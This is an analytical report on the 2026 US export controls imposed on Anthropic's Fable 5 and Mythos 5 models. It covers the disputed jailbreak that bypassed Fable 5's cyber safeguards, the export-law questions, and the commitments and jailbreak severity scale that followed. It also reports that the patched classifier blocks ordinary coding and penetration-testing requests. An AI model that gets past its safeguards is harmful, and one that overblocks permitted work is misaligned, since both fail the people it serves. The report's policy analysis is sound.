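Sacks set out the administration's case on Saturday, June 13, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then "reluctantly" imposed the export control and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic patched the flaw. He considered any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon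 to be serious. He also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, because it called itself a safety-first company and had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

Sacks no longer ran AI policy at the White House, and he said his post reflected what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. The officials who spoke to Politico described the refusal in milder terms. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Fortune (2026) reports that senior officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

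Whether that amounts to a refusal depends partly on how long Anthropic had to respond. A company that asks for details of an unspecified threat before withdrawing its main product is not necessarily refusing to fix it. But for the officials, every hour of delay left the model available to anyone who had found the same technique. Anthropic could have suspended Fable 5 for a weekend while it investigated. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access, the order "would have never happened".

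Anthropic argued that the flaw did not justify a recall. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behavior, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviors. No tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The narrow one that officials had described to the company was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that if such a finding were enough to recall a model, no developer could release one, because nobody yet knows how to make safeguards impossible to bypass.

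Anthropic later tested its claim that other models could do the same. It reported on June 30 that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws Fable 5 had found for Amazon. All eight models it tried, including its own weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report.

These results are strong evidence that the output in Amazon's report added little to what an attacker could already get elsewhere. They don't show how much more someone could have extracted from Fable 5 by persisting with the same technique, which was the government's larger worry. Anthropic's first public account, on June 12, was incomplete. It described the findings as a small number of known, minor flaws, and Anthropic didn't acknowledge the attack code until its June 30 account.

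The government has published neither the NSA's review nor any tests of its own, so its evidence is harder to assess. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That may be a reason to treat Mythos 5 differently, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak gave Fable's users the abilities of Mythos 5, which was the point in dispute.

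Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. On June 14, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, and others published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. By the next day, more than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed it.

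The signatories argued that the jailbreak only enabled a review of code for security flaws, which they did not consider an offensive capability, according to SC Media. They also pointed out that the shutdown took the models away from defenders while attackers could still use others. Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. A user could not give Fable 5 the entire core of the Linux operating system and ask for every security bug, and Amazon did not claim otherwise.

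The signatories' experience gives their view of ordinary security work considerable weight. Many of them also used such models in their jobs and wanted them back. Although they were defending Anthropic, they called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, while the company was advertising Mythos 5 as the best in the world at it. Officials who believed Anthropic's description had more reason to worry about a breach in the barrier between the two models.

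The jailbreak also can't fully explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, because the partners who used that model already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. Officials were separately concerned about who those partners were. Several weeks earlier, the administration had approved access to Mythos for 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the expansion damaged trust in Anthropic and that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic told them that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

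According to Tom's Hardware's summary, Semafor also reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a Chinese-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. The suspicion fits Lutnick's stated reason, diversion to foreign military intelligence, better than Amazon's findings do. If it was decisive, patching Fable 5 would have addressed only part of the government's objection.

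Some observers suspected the order was revenge for Anthropic's refusal to loosen its restrictions on military use. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's decision to drop the company, as Rozenshtein notes. Hegseth's reaction shows how parts of the administration felt about Anthropic, but no published account of June 12 places him on the calls or in the meeting that preceded the order.

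Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked when the government had first raised its concerns with Anthropic, whether it had requested a voluntary pause, and whether it had given the company the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether his department had judged them by the same standard. They wanted answers by June 26.

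## Whether export law lets the government withdraw a hosted model

Lutnick's June 12 letter required a license to export Anthropic's models, but did not order the company to switch them off. The requirement could therefore apply to ordinary users only if letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export. Commerce can almost certainly control exports of a model's weights, and it has a reasonable argument for controlling some of the answers a model gives. No court has decided whether it can control foreigners' use of the model itself, and the department's earlier positions weigh against that authority.

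### How an is-informed letter works

Under most export controls, BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and any company that wants to send one to a restricted destination has to apply for a license. An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it and takes effect immediately.

Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters told exporters they needed a license to deal with particular customers who might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. The government kept the letters private, and they often came before broader public restrictions. Shipping a chip to China is plainly an export, but the Anthropic letter applied the same tool to an online service and to every foreign person in the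 world.

Agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it takes effect, but Congress exempted Commerce's work under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from that requirement (50 U.S.C. § 4821). The exemption also covers published export regulations, though the president must notify two congressional committees before amending them. A letter to one company does not amend a regulation, so Commerce can send it the same day it decides to.

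BIS can also impose a license requirement without the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

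Applying for a license would probably not have helped Anthropic, because BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial under the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited. The requirement was to last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic's realistic option was therefore to persuade Lutnick to withdraw the first letter.

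Ignoring the letter would have been dangerous because ECRA makes it unlawful to violate an export order, or to attempt, conspire or help someone else to do so. Civil liability is strict, so a company can owe a penalty for an export it did not intend, and a user's jailbreak would not automatically excuse the developer, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains. A company that could not tell a Canadian customer from an American one had good reason to cut off both, even if it doubted that the order was lawful.

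### The two provisions Lutnick cited

One of the two is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* sets out in full. It lets BIS notify a company that "specific exports" need a license because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea.

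The regulation defines a military-intelligence "end use" narrowly, as making, operating, maintaining or repairing weapons and other listed military items in support of an intelligence branch of the armed forces. A Russian officer's use of Fable 5 to break into a bank would not obviously meet that definition. But BIS can also act on a risk of diversion to a military-intelligence "end user", such as Russia's GRU, and that ground suits a general-purpose model better.

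The letter's worldwide scope is harder to explain. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but considers a license requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, unprecedented. The government's best answer is that diversion happens through third countries. A ban limited to Russian addresses would not stop an intelligence officer who opens an account that appears to belong to a French company. This is a better reason for strict checks on foreign customers than for a ban on Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whom the company knows.

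The regulation also doesn't define "unacceptable". *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible standards. Commerce could ask how much a model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, or it could act whenever a model has a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's comparisons with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 matter only under the first standard. The second would cover nearly every frontier model, but Hoefer argues in its favor that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late.

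The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control their export, including through interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". This is the government's best statutory text, because Congress expected Commerce to use private notices for new technologies before writing full regulations.

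However, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, several agencies identify such technologies through a continuing process that must include a public comment period. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed this process. The public accounts of the June letter mention no such identification.

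Kessler was describing how BIS issues is-informed letters in general, and section 744.22 indeed requires no interagency step. But section 4817 requires one before the Secretary can use the power it grants, so his testimony does not settle the question. The exemption in section 4821 does not remove the comment period either, because it lifts the procedural rules in title 5 of the U.S. Code, and this comment period is part of ECRA itself. The government could reply that interim controls are useless if they have to wait for public comment, but the text can also mean that they fill the gap between identifying a technology and publishing regulations on it.

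### Controlling the weights

The EAR cover nearly all commodities, software and technology in the United States, whether or not they appear on the control list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Commerce therefore did not have to list Fable 5 before restricting it, but it did have to be able to describe the model as a commodity, software or technology.

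Under the EAR, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown observes that the June letter does not identify the item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would be required. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit export control best because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put some weights on the control list in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Commerce kept its power to impose another control after that one was removed.

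Sending a file of weights to a server in another country would be a transmission out of the United States, which is the ordinary meaning of "export." No court has ruled on this, but it is the strongest part of the government's position. But it gives the government little power to withdraw a hosted model, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. A control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein warns that it could bar some of the researchers best able to fix the flaw that worried the government.

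Commerce could instead call a model software, which would avoid having to say what the model is required for, but would create a problem with deemed exports, which are releases to foreign nationals inside the United States. These cover technology and source code, "but not object code", under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*. Source code is what programmers write, and object code is the version a computer runs. If a running model is closer to object code, a French engineer in San Francisco can use it without a deemed export taking place.

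### Controlling the answers

Commerce has a better argument for treating the model's answers as exports, because the user does receive those. The Just Security article on model outputs argues that the export rules apply to information based on its content, so a document that explains how to build a controlled item is controlled whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it.

The article supports this with tests by the Law Reform Institute. The institute asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment, without using jailbreaks. Every model gave information in at least one category that would probably qualify as controlled technical data. The institute did not build anything from the answers, so it could not confirm that they were accurate. The data fell under the State Department's arms regulations, which are separate from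 the EAR but define controlled information in similar ways.

On this theory the developer is the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and which safeguards apply. The EAR exclude published information, but the developer could not easily rely on that exclusion just because its model learned from public documents. A model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and it gives the answer to one person rather than to the public.

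The relevant answers from Fable 5 would be ones that help with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein notes that the EAR already cover some equipment and software for conducting such attacks, so information necessary to develop or use those items could be controlled technology. The attack code that Fable 5 wrote for Amazon's researchers might qualify if it met the technical definitions.

But Lutnick's letter did not restrict any category of answer. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that it named the two models but no controlled items that their answers might help someone make. Most of what Fable 5 produced had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. To justify banning the whole model over a few dangerous answers, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate those answers from harmless ones. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

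The government's case, as the export lawyer Loveless puts it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This would be a sensible defense of a short emergency pause, but it becomes less convincing the longer a ban lasts without the government publishing evidence. When the Just Security article appeared, BIS had issued no authoritative guidance on model outputs, so developers had no official test for which answers were export-controlled.

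### Controlling access to the model

The June letter went further and treated access to the model as a release of it. Lutnick's June 26 letter confirms this reading. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes its promise that Anthropic would no longer need a license for deemed exports of Mythos 5 to the listed organizations' "foreign national employees". The promise would have been unnecessary if those employees' use of the model had never been an export.

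That is hard to reconcile with the Bureau of Industry and Security's own definition. Under the bureau's *Release*, a company releases technology or software when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when the two sides exchange technology or source code orally or in writing. Commerce could call a chat with Fable 5 a written exchange, but the user receives only answers, so that claim would depend on the narrower argument about outputs.

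The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) adopted this definition in a rule that redefined many of the EAR's basic terms. The definition is met only if controlled information is actually revealed. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions* explains that briefly seeing an item, or having theoretical access to it, is not necessarily enough.

BIS had taken a similar approach to cloud computing. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies have widely relied on the three opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. An agency can change its interpretation, but Commerce announced no change before it sent the letter.

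The government's strongest reply is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to get much of the technology without the weights. Anthropic would find it awkward to dismiss this risk because the company has itself warned about distillation.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a release of the model, because the EAR do not treat object code as a release of the source code. They exclude object code from deemed exports even though a skilled programmer can work backward from it, slowly and imperfectly, to something like the source code.

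The comparison is persuasive for foreigners inside the United States but weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For a user in Shanghai, Anthropic would need the simpler argument that it sent answers, not the program. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions. The risk of distillation could justify limits on heavy users or a ban on particular laboratories, but it hardly justifies requiring a Canadian programmer to get a license to ask a single question.

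The EAR do not cover software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this exception a plausible defense for Anthropic, but the way Anthropic released its models weakens it. Anthropic gave the public access to Fable 5 without publishing the software, so customers could not copy it or give it to anyone. Mythos 5 was not open to the public. The exception fits models with published weights much better, so export law gives the government the least power over models that nobody can recall.

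### What Congress thought the law covered

In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate under ECRA, alongside exports and transfers. BIS did not then regard cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate sponsors' announcement, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Senator McCormick's office, 2025), states that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access".

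Critics of the June letter argue that Congress would not be trying to create this power through the Remote Access Security Act if Commerce already had it. The bill is fair evidence of how lawmakers understood existing law, but it does not prove what that law means. Legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and a different Congress wrote ECRA in 2018. The bill's supporters were also thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American AI chips through the cloud. The bill was still pending on June 25, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

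Even if the bill became law, Commerce's control over hosted models would have limits. The government would first have to determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. That determination would provide the finding about remote use that the current definitions lack. Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item subject to export controls.

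Other existing powers fit online services better but cover fewer people. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) explains that ECRA also directs the president to control what Americans do in connection with foreign military intelligence services. Commerce could plausibly use this power to stop Anthropic from serving Russia's military intelligence agency without proving that access is an export, but not to stop it from serving a hospital in Toronto.

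Sanctions law might also let the government withdraw a hosted model. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), already cover certain cloud-based services. However, IEEPA protects trade in "informational materials", such as publications and films, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, it has no close equivalent to an is-informed letter.

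### What a court could review

Section 4821 also removes the usual way to challenge an agency in court. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges set aside a decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence, but Congress exempted ECRA decisions from those provisions. Anthropic's main public objections to the June letter were that the jailbreak was minor, that other models could do the same things, and that Commerce had singled out one company without explaining why. A judge could not use the exempted provisions to strike down the letter on any of these grounds.

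A challenger can still argue that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. Where Congress has ruled out ordinary judicial review, judges usually require a clear violation of the statute, not just a doubtful interpretation of it.

The missing identification under section 4817 is a good candidate, because the statute makes identification a condition of the power. The same section also provides that Commerce "may not control under this subsection" any technology within IEEPA's exceptions, including the one for informational materials. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this as a limit that the export regulations lack, but Congress wrote it into ECRA for controls under section 4817. If a court accepted that Fable 5 or its answers were informational materials, Commerce could not rely on section 4817. It would still have section 744.22, to which the prohibition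 does not apply.

Arguments about "release" and object code may be easier to win on the text, but a win would be less durable because they depend largely on BIS's own regulations. Those regulations show how much of its authority BIS has used, not how much it has. If a court ruled that answering a prompt is not a release, BIS could try to rewrite the definition without public comment. A challenger would then have to show that ECRA itself does not authorize the new definition.

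A broader objection is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of vast economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that, under this doctrine and other principles of administrative law, an agency would need new legislation to license frontier models. The June letter covered one company, but its reasoning could extend to any American cloud service with foreign users. The government would answer that Congress wrote export law broadly so that officials could respond to new threats. No court has applied the doctrine to an AI export control.

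The First Amendment may not stop the government from using export law to restrict a model's weights. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export license before publishing his encryption program. A federal district court treated software as speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit declined to extend this to object code, which communicates with a machine rather than with people. Mark and Scher note that the case is not binding precedent. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people use to create it, but not its weights.

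They also think courts could uphold a licensing system even if it restricted protected speech, partly because it would give developers procedural safeguards. The June letter is harder to defend on that basis. It had an application process, but Commerce had published no criteria for granting a license or lifting the requirement, and the House members had to ask who would decide. Anthropic might also have argued that the government took away its business without fair notice or a chance to respond. Courts have not tested either argument against an order like this one.

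### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June letter in federal court in Washington, D.C. Anthropic itself did not sue. Legion, based in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its software developers include Canadians working from Canada, who lost access to Fable 5 when Anthropic shut it down. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to request a temporary block in the meantime.

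According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argues that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA. Legion also argues that the model and its answers are informational materials. Because Legion's developers are in Canada, the case would directly test whether remote use from abroad is an export. The court would not need to decide what counts as a deemed export inside the United States. The government could object that Anthropic chose to cut off Legion's American staff and was never ordered to.

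A week after Legion sued, Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls and announced that the models no longer needed an export license, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. No report of a ruling in the lawsuit had appeared by early December 2026. Judges normally dismiss a case once the disputed order has ended, since they have nothing left to set aside. They can still hear it if the government withdrew the order voluntarily and might impose it again.

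Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, gave that possibility as his reason for suing. "Who's to say they can't do this any other time against another company", he asked in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Kessler's July testimony to Congress supports Rothrock's concern. Kessler said that BIS has "tools at our disposal" against developers that stay outside the voluntary process in the June executive order, and that companies now know this.

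## June and July 2026: the terms on which Anthropic and OpenAI released their models

The Commerce Department ended Anthropic's shutdown with two letters. The first, dated June 26, 2026, let listed American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The second, dated June 30, dropped the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By then Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's safeguards and made promises about future models. Most of those promises had no deadline or measurable standard. In the same weeks OpenAI held back the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although no published order required it to.

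### The June 26 letter

Lutnick addressed the letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and chief compute officer, who had met with him in the days before. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Dario Amodei took a hands-off role in the talks, which helped reduce friction. Officials had told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns. Neither side had yet explained publicly what that involved.

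Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and named the partners in an annex. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in the month, so many of them presumably still had no access.

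The exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and of the listed organizations. A Canadian engineer at a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5, but an unlisted Canadian company could not.

Lutnick left all other requirements in force "until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). These included the entire license requirement for Fable 5. As the letter was worded, Anthropic's foreign engineers could work with Mythos 5 but still needed a license for Fable 5, even though it had more safeguards. The sequence makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the models, since they could vet a hundred organizations but not the general public.

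*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that critics called the selection unfair and opaque. A place on the list was also not secure, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios. He could also adjust the license requirements on both models if circumstances changed. The letter mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government, but the published passages do not make breaking that commitment a ground for restoring the controls. Lutnick added that ground four days later.

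### The June 30 letter and its three commitments

In the second letter Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls outright. Anthropic no longer needed a license for any export of "the Mythos or Fable models", including deemed exports, according to the text quoted by Fox Business. He based the decision partly on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks that the models "now presented", and partly on what Anthropic had done and promised. Thomas and colleagues list three promises:

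- to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the two models
- to work diligently with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to inform the government of any malicious activity

Reports differ on one word of the first promise. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, quote Lutnick as writing "deter", while Reuters and a New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald have "detecting". Detecting is the more demanding duty because the company has to look for problems. Neither version defines a security risk or sets a deadline for fixing one.

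The promise on protocols covers every future model, but it requires Anthropic only to cooperate. A company could work diligently with officials for a month, disagree with them, and release its model without obviously breaking such a promise.

The duty to report is much stricter if read literally. People constantly try to misuse popular AI models, and "any malicious activity" would include a single user's attempt to write a fraudulent email. Anthropic almost certainly did not mean to report every such attempt, and its published version is narrower. But Commerce could more easily allege a failure to report under the letter's wording than under Anthropic's.

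### The four commitments Anthropic published

Anthropic set out a fuller list on June 30, when it announced Fable 5's return. It said the list mixed existing work and new proposals, which it would scale up as the government finalized its framework for reviewing models.

| Commitment | Most definite part | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for government testers | Testers get the safeguards as well as the model, before broad release | Number of days, and who decides which models qualify |
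| Information about jailbreaks and misuse | Officials get threat reports before publication, and Anthropic joins the clearinghouse for software flaws | What counts as "significant", and how fast is "quickly" |
| Joint research | Anthropic creates dedicated teams and gives the government computing power | Number of staff and amount of computing |
| A common industry standard | Anthropic contributes tests and tools | Who sets the standard, and when |

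The promise of early access, which matters most for future releases, applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. A cheaper model that only matched Fable 5 might not qualify under that wording, even if its safeguards were much weaker. The letter's promise to work on protocols for future models has no such limit.

Anthropic promised this access before "broad release", so it could give a new model to selected customers before government testers had finished, or perhaps even started, testing it. Under Executive Order 14409, the government would get access first and trusted partners second. Anthropic did not promise to wait for the test results, follow the testers' advice, or withdraw a model when officials asked. The two sides had argued about this last point on June 12.

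It is also unclear whether Lutnick's letter refers to these four commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed. A more detailed document, if one exists, may contain the missing deadlines and definitions. Otherwise, the two sides have only general language to rely on in a dispute.

In practice, Commerce has judged Anthropic's compliance by whether the company did what officials asked. When asked on September 1 whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick said that the administration trusted Anthropic and explained, "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Those requests may have gone further than anything Anthropic had promised in public.

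### The reservation clause

At the end of the June 30 letter, Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" and to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement". According to Thomas and colleagues, who quote the letter, it may do so "should circumstances change" or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

The trigger for changed circumstances does not depend on Anthropic's conduct. A new jailbreak, a leak at one of Anthropic's partners, or new intelligence about a foreign military's plans could satisfy it. Commerce might even argue that a change in its own assessment was enough. This trigger is so broad that Commerce would rarely need the other one, a breach by Anthropic. Naming breach separately still puts pressure on the company, because it makes Anthropic's future cooperation part of the case for leaving the models alone.

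The clause also links current models to later ones, because the commitments cover future models while the decisions that Commerce may reconsider concern Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under the published wording, a dispute over how Anthropic handled its next model could therefore be grounds for restricting a model that customers already use.

The controls are gone, and in the clause Commerce only reserves the right to reconsider. They would not return automatically if Anthropic broke its word. Commerce would have to act again under export law (a later section covers its options after a breach), and it could send a new is-informed letter even if it had not reserved the right to do so. In practice, the clause serves as a warning to Anthropic and weakens any later argument that the company had taken the matter as settled.

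Spencer Fane criticizes the letter because it doesn't define criteria for reimposing controls or guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic therefore can't tell how serious a new jailbreak would have to be before Commerce acted, and it could again have only hours to respond. The published passages also contain no end date for the commitments or the reservation. The agreement can't simply expire the way Google DeepMind's memorandum with Britain will, and Anthropic has no date after which it could stop cooperating without risking a charge of breach.

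The letter also gives customers nothing, although they lost both models for 18 days. Spencer Fane points out that many contracts would not have helped them. Service credits usually cover short technical outages and termination rights cover long failures, but an 18-day shutdown by the government falls between the two. The firm advises customers to demand a contractual right to prompt notice if the government threatens a model they depend on, since the letter doesn't require anyone to tell them.

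### What changed in Fable 5

Before Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the technique described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest, the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure measures the repair of one known flaw, not the share of all jailbreaks that the classifier stops. An attacker who finds a different technique has a different chance of success.

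Since the repair, the classifier has flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When it flags a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not publish the rate of these mistakes, so outsiders can't weigh them against the repair's benefit. It promised to refine the classifier to reduce them.

That promise could lead to a dispute later. If Anthropic loosens the classifier so that it interferes less with programmers, and someone then gets past it, Commerce might call this a failure to address security risks. Anthropic could reply that it never agreed to keep a particular setting. The letter's published passages and the four commitments don't establish who decides how strict the safeguards must be.

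Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the new ones, and that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is true, government testers thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when Commerce forced the shutdown, which would support Anthropic's claim that Amazon had found only a minor gap. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account because CAISI no longer publishes its research.

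The repair also fits the government's spoken complaints better than it fits Lutnick's stated reason, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The new classifier examines users' requests rather than their identities, and Anthropic announced no nationality check. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* notes that it remained unclear what the company had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. Commerce may have reasoned that a Russian officer who gets only harmless answers is no threat, which would be sensible but would mean that the real issue had been the quality of the safeguards from the start.

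### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for judging how severe a jailbreak was. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cites a source familiar with the dispute who said such a standard might have prevented the export controls. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5's return.

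The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic proposes scoring a jailbreak on four points and adding up the results:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
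- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Assessors may raise the total if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and record the jailbreak as CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

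Amazon's finding would probably be a CJS-0 as well, because weaker models had matched it in Anthropic's tests. The scale therefore incorporates the position Anthropic took against the government in June. That position is reasonable for judging how much harm one more jailbreak adds. But a danger shared by the whole industry would also score zero, and each powerful new model that became widely available would lower the scores of jailbreaks in all the others. The scale would not help an official who thinks several companies' models are already too dangerous.

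The draft is more useful for explaining which uses Anthropic itself allows and blocks. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems and other plainly harmful work. They also block penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, until Anthropic has a better way to recognize legitimate testers. Anthropic allows the model to look for security flaws that other widely available models can already find, although the classifiers still block many such requests as a precaution. It wants to stop the model from finding flaws that only top experts could otherwise identify.

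For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic said it would begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity, and it set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It did not commit to taking a model offline at any severity level. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wanted the government to have its own process for collecting jailbreak reports, grading their severity and matching the response to the grade. That would avoid leaving the grading to companies with a commercial interest in a low score.

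### GPT-5.6: a limited release without an order

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the model's release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

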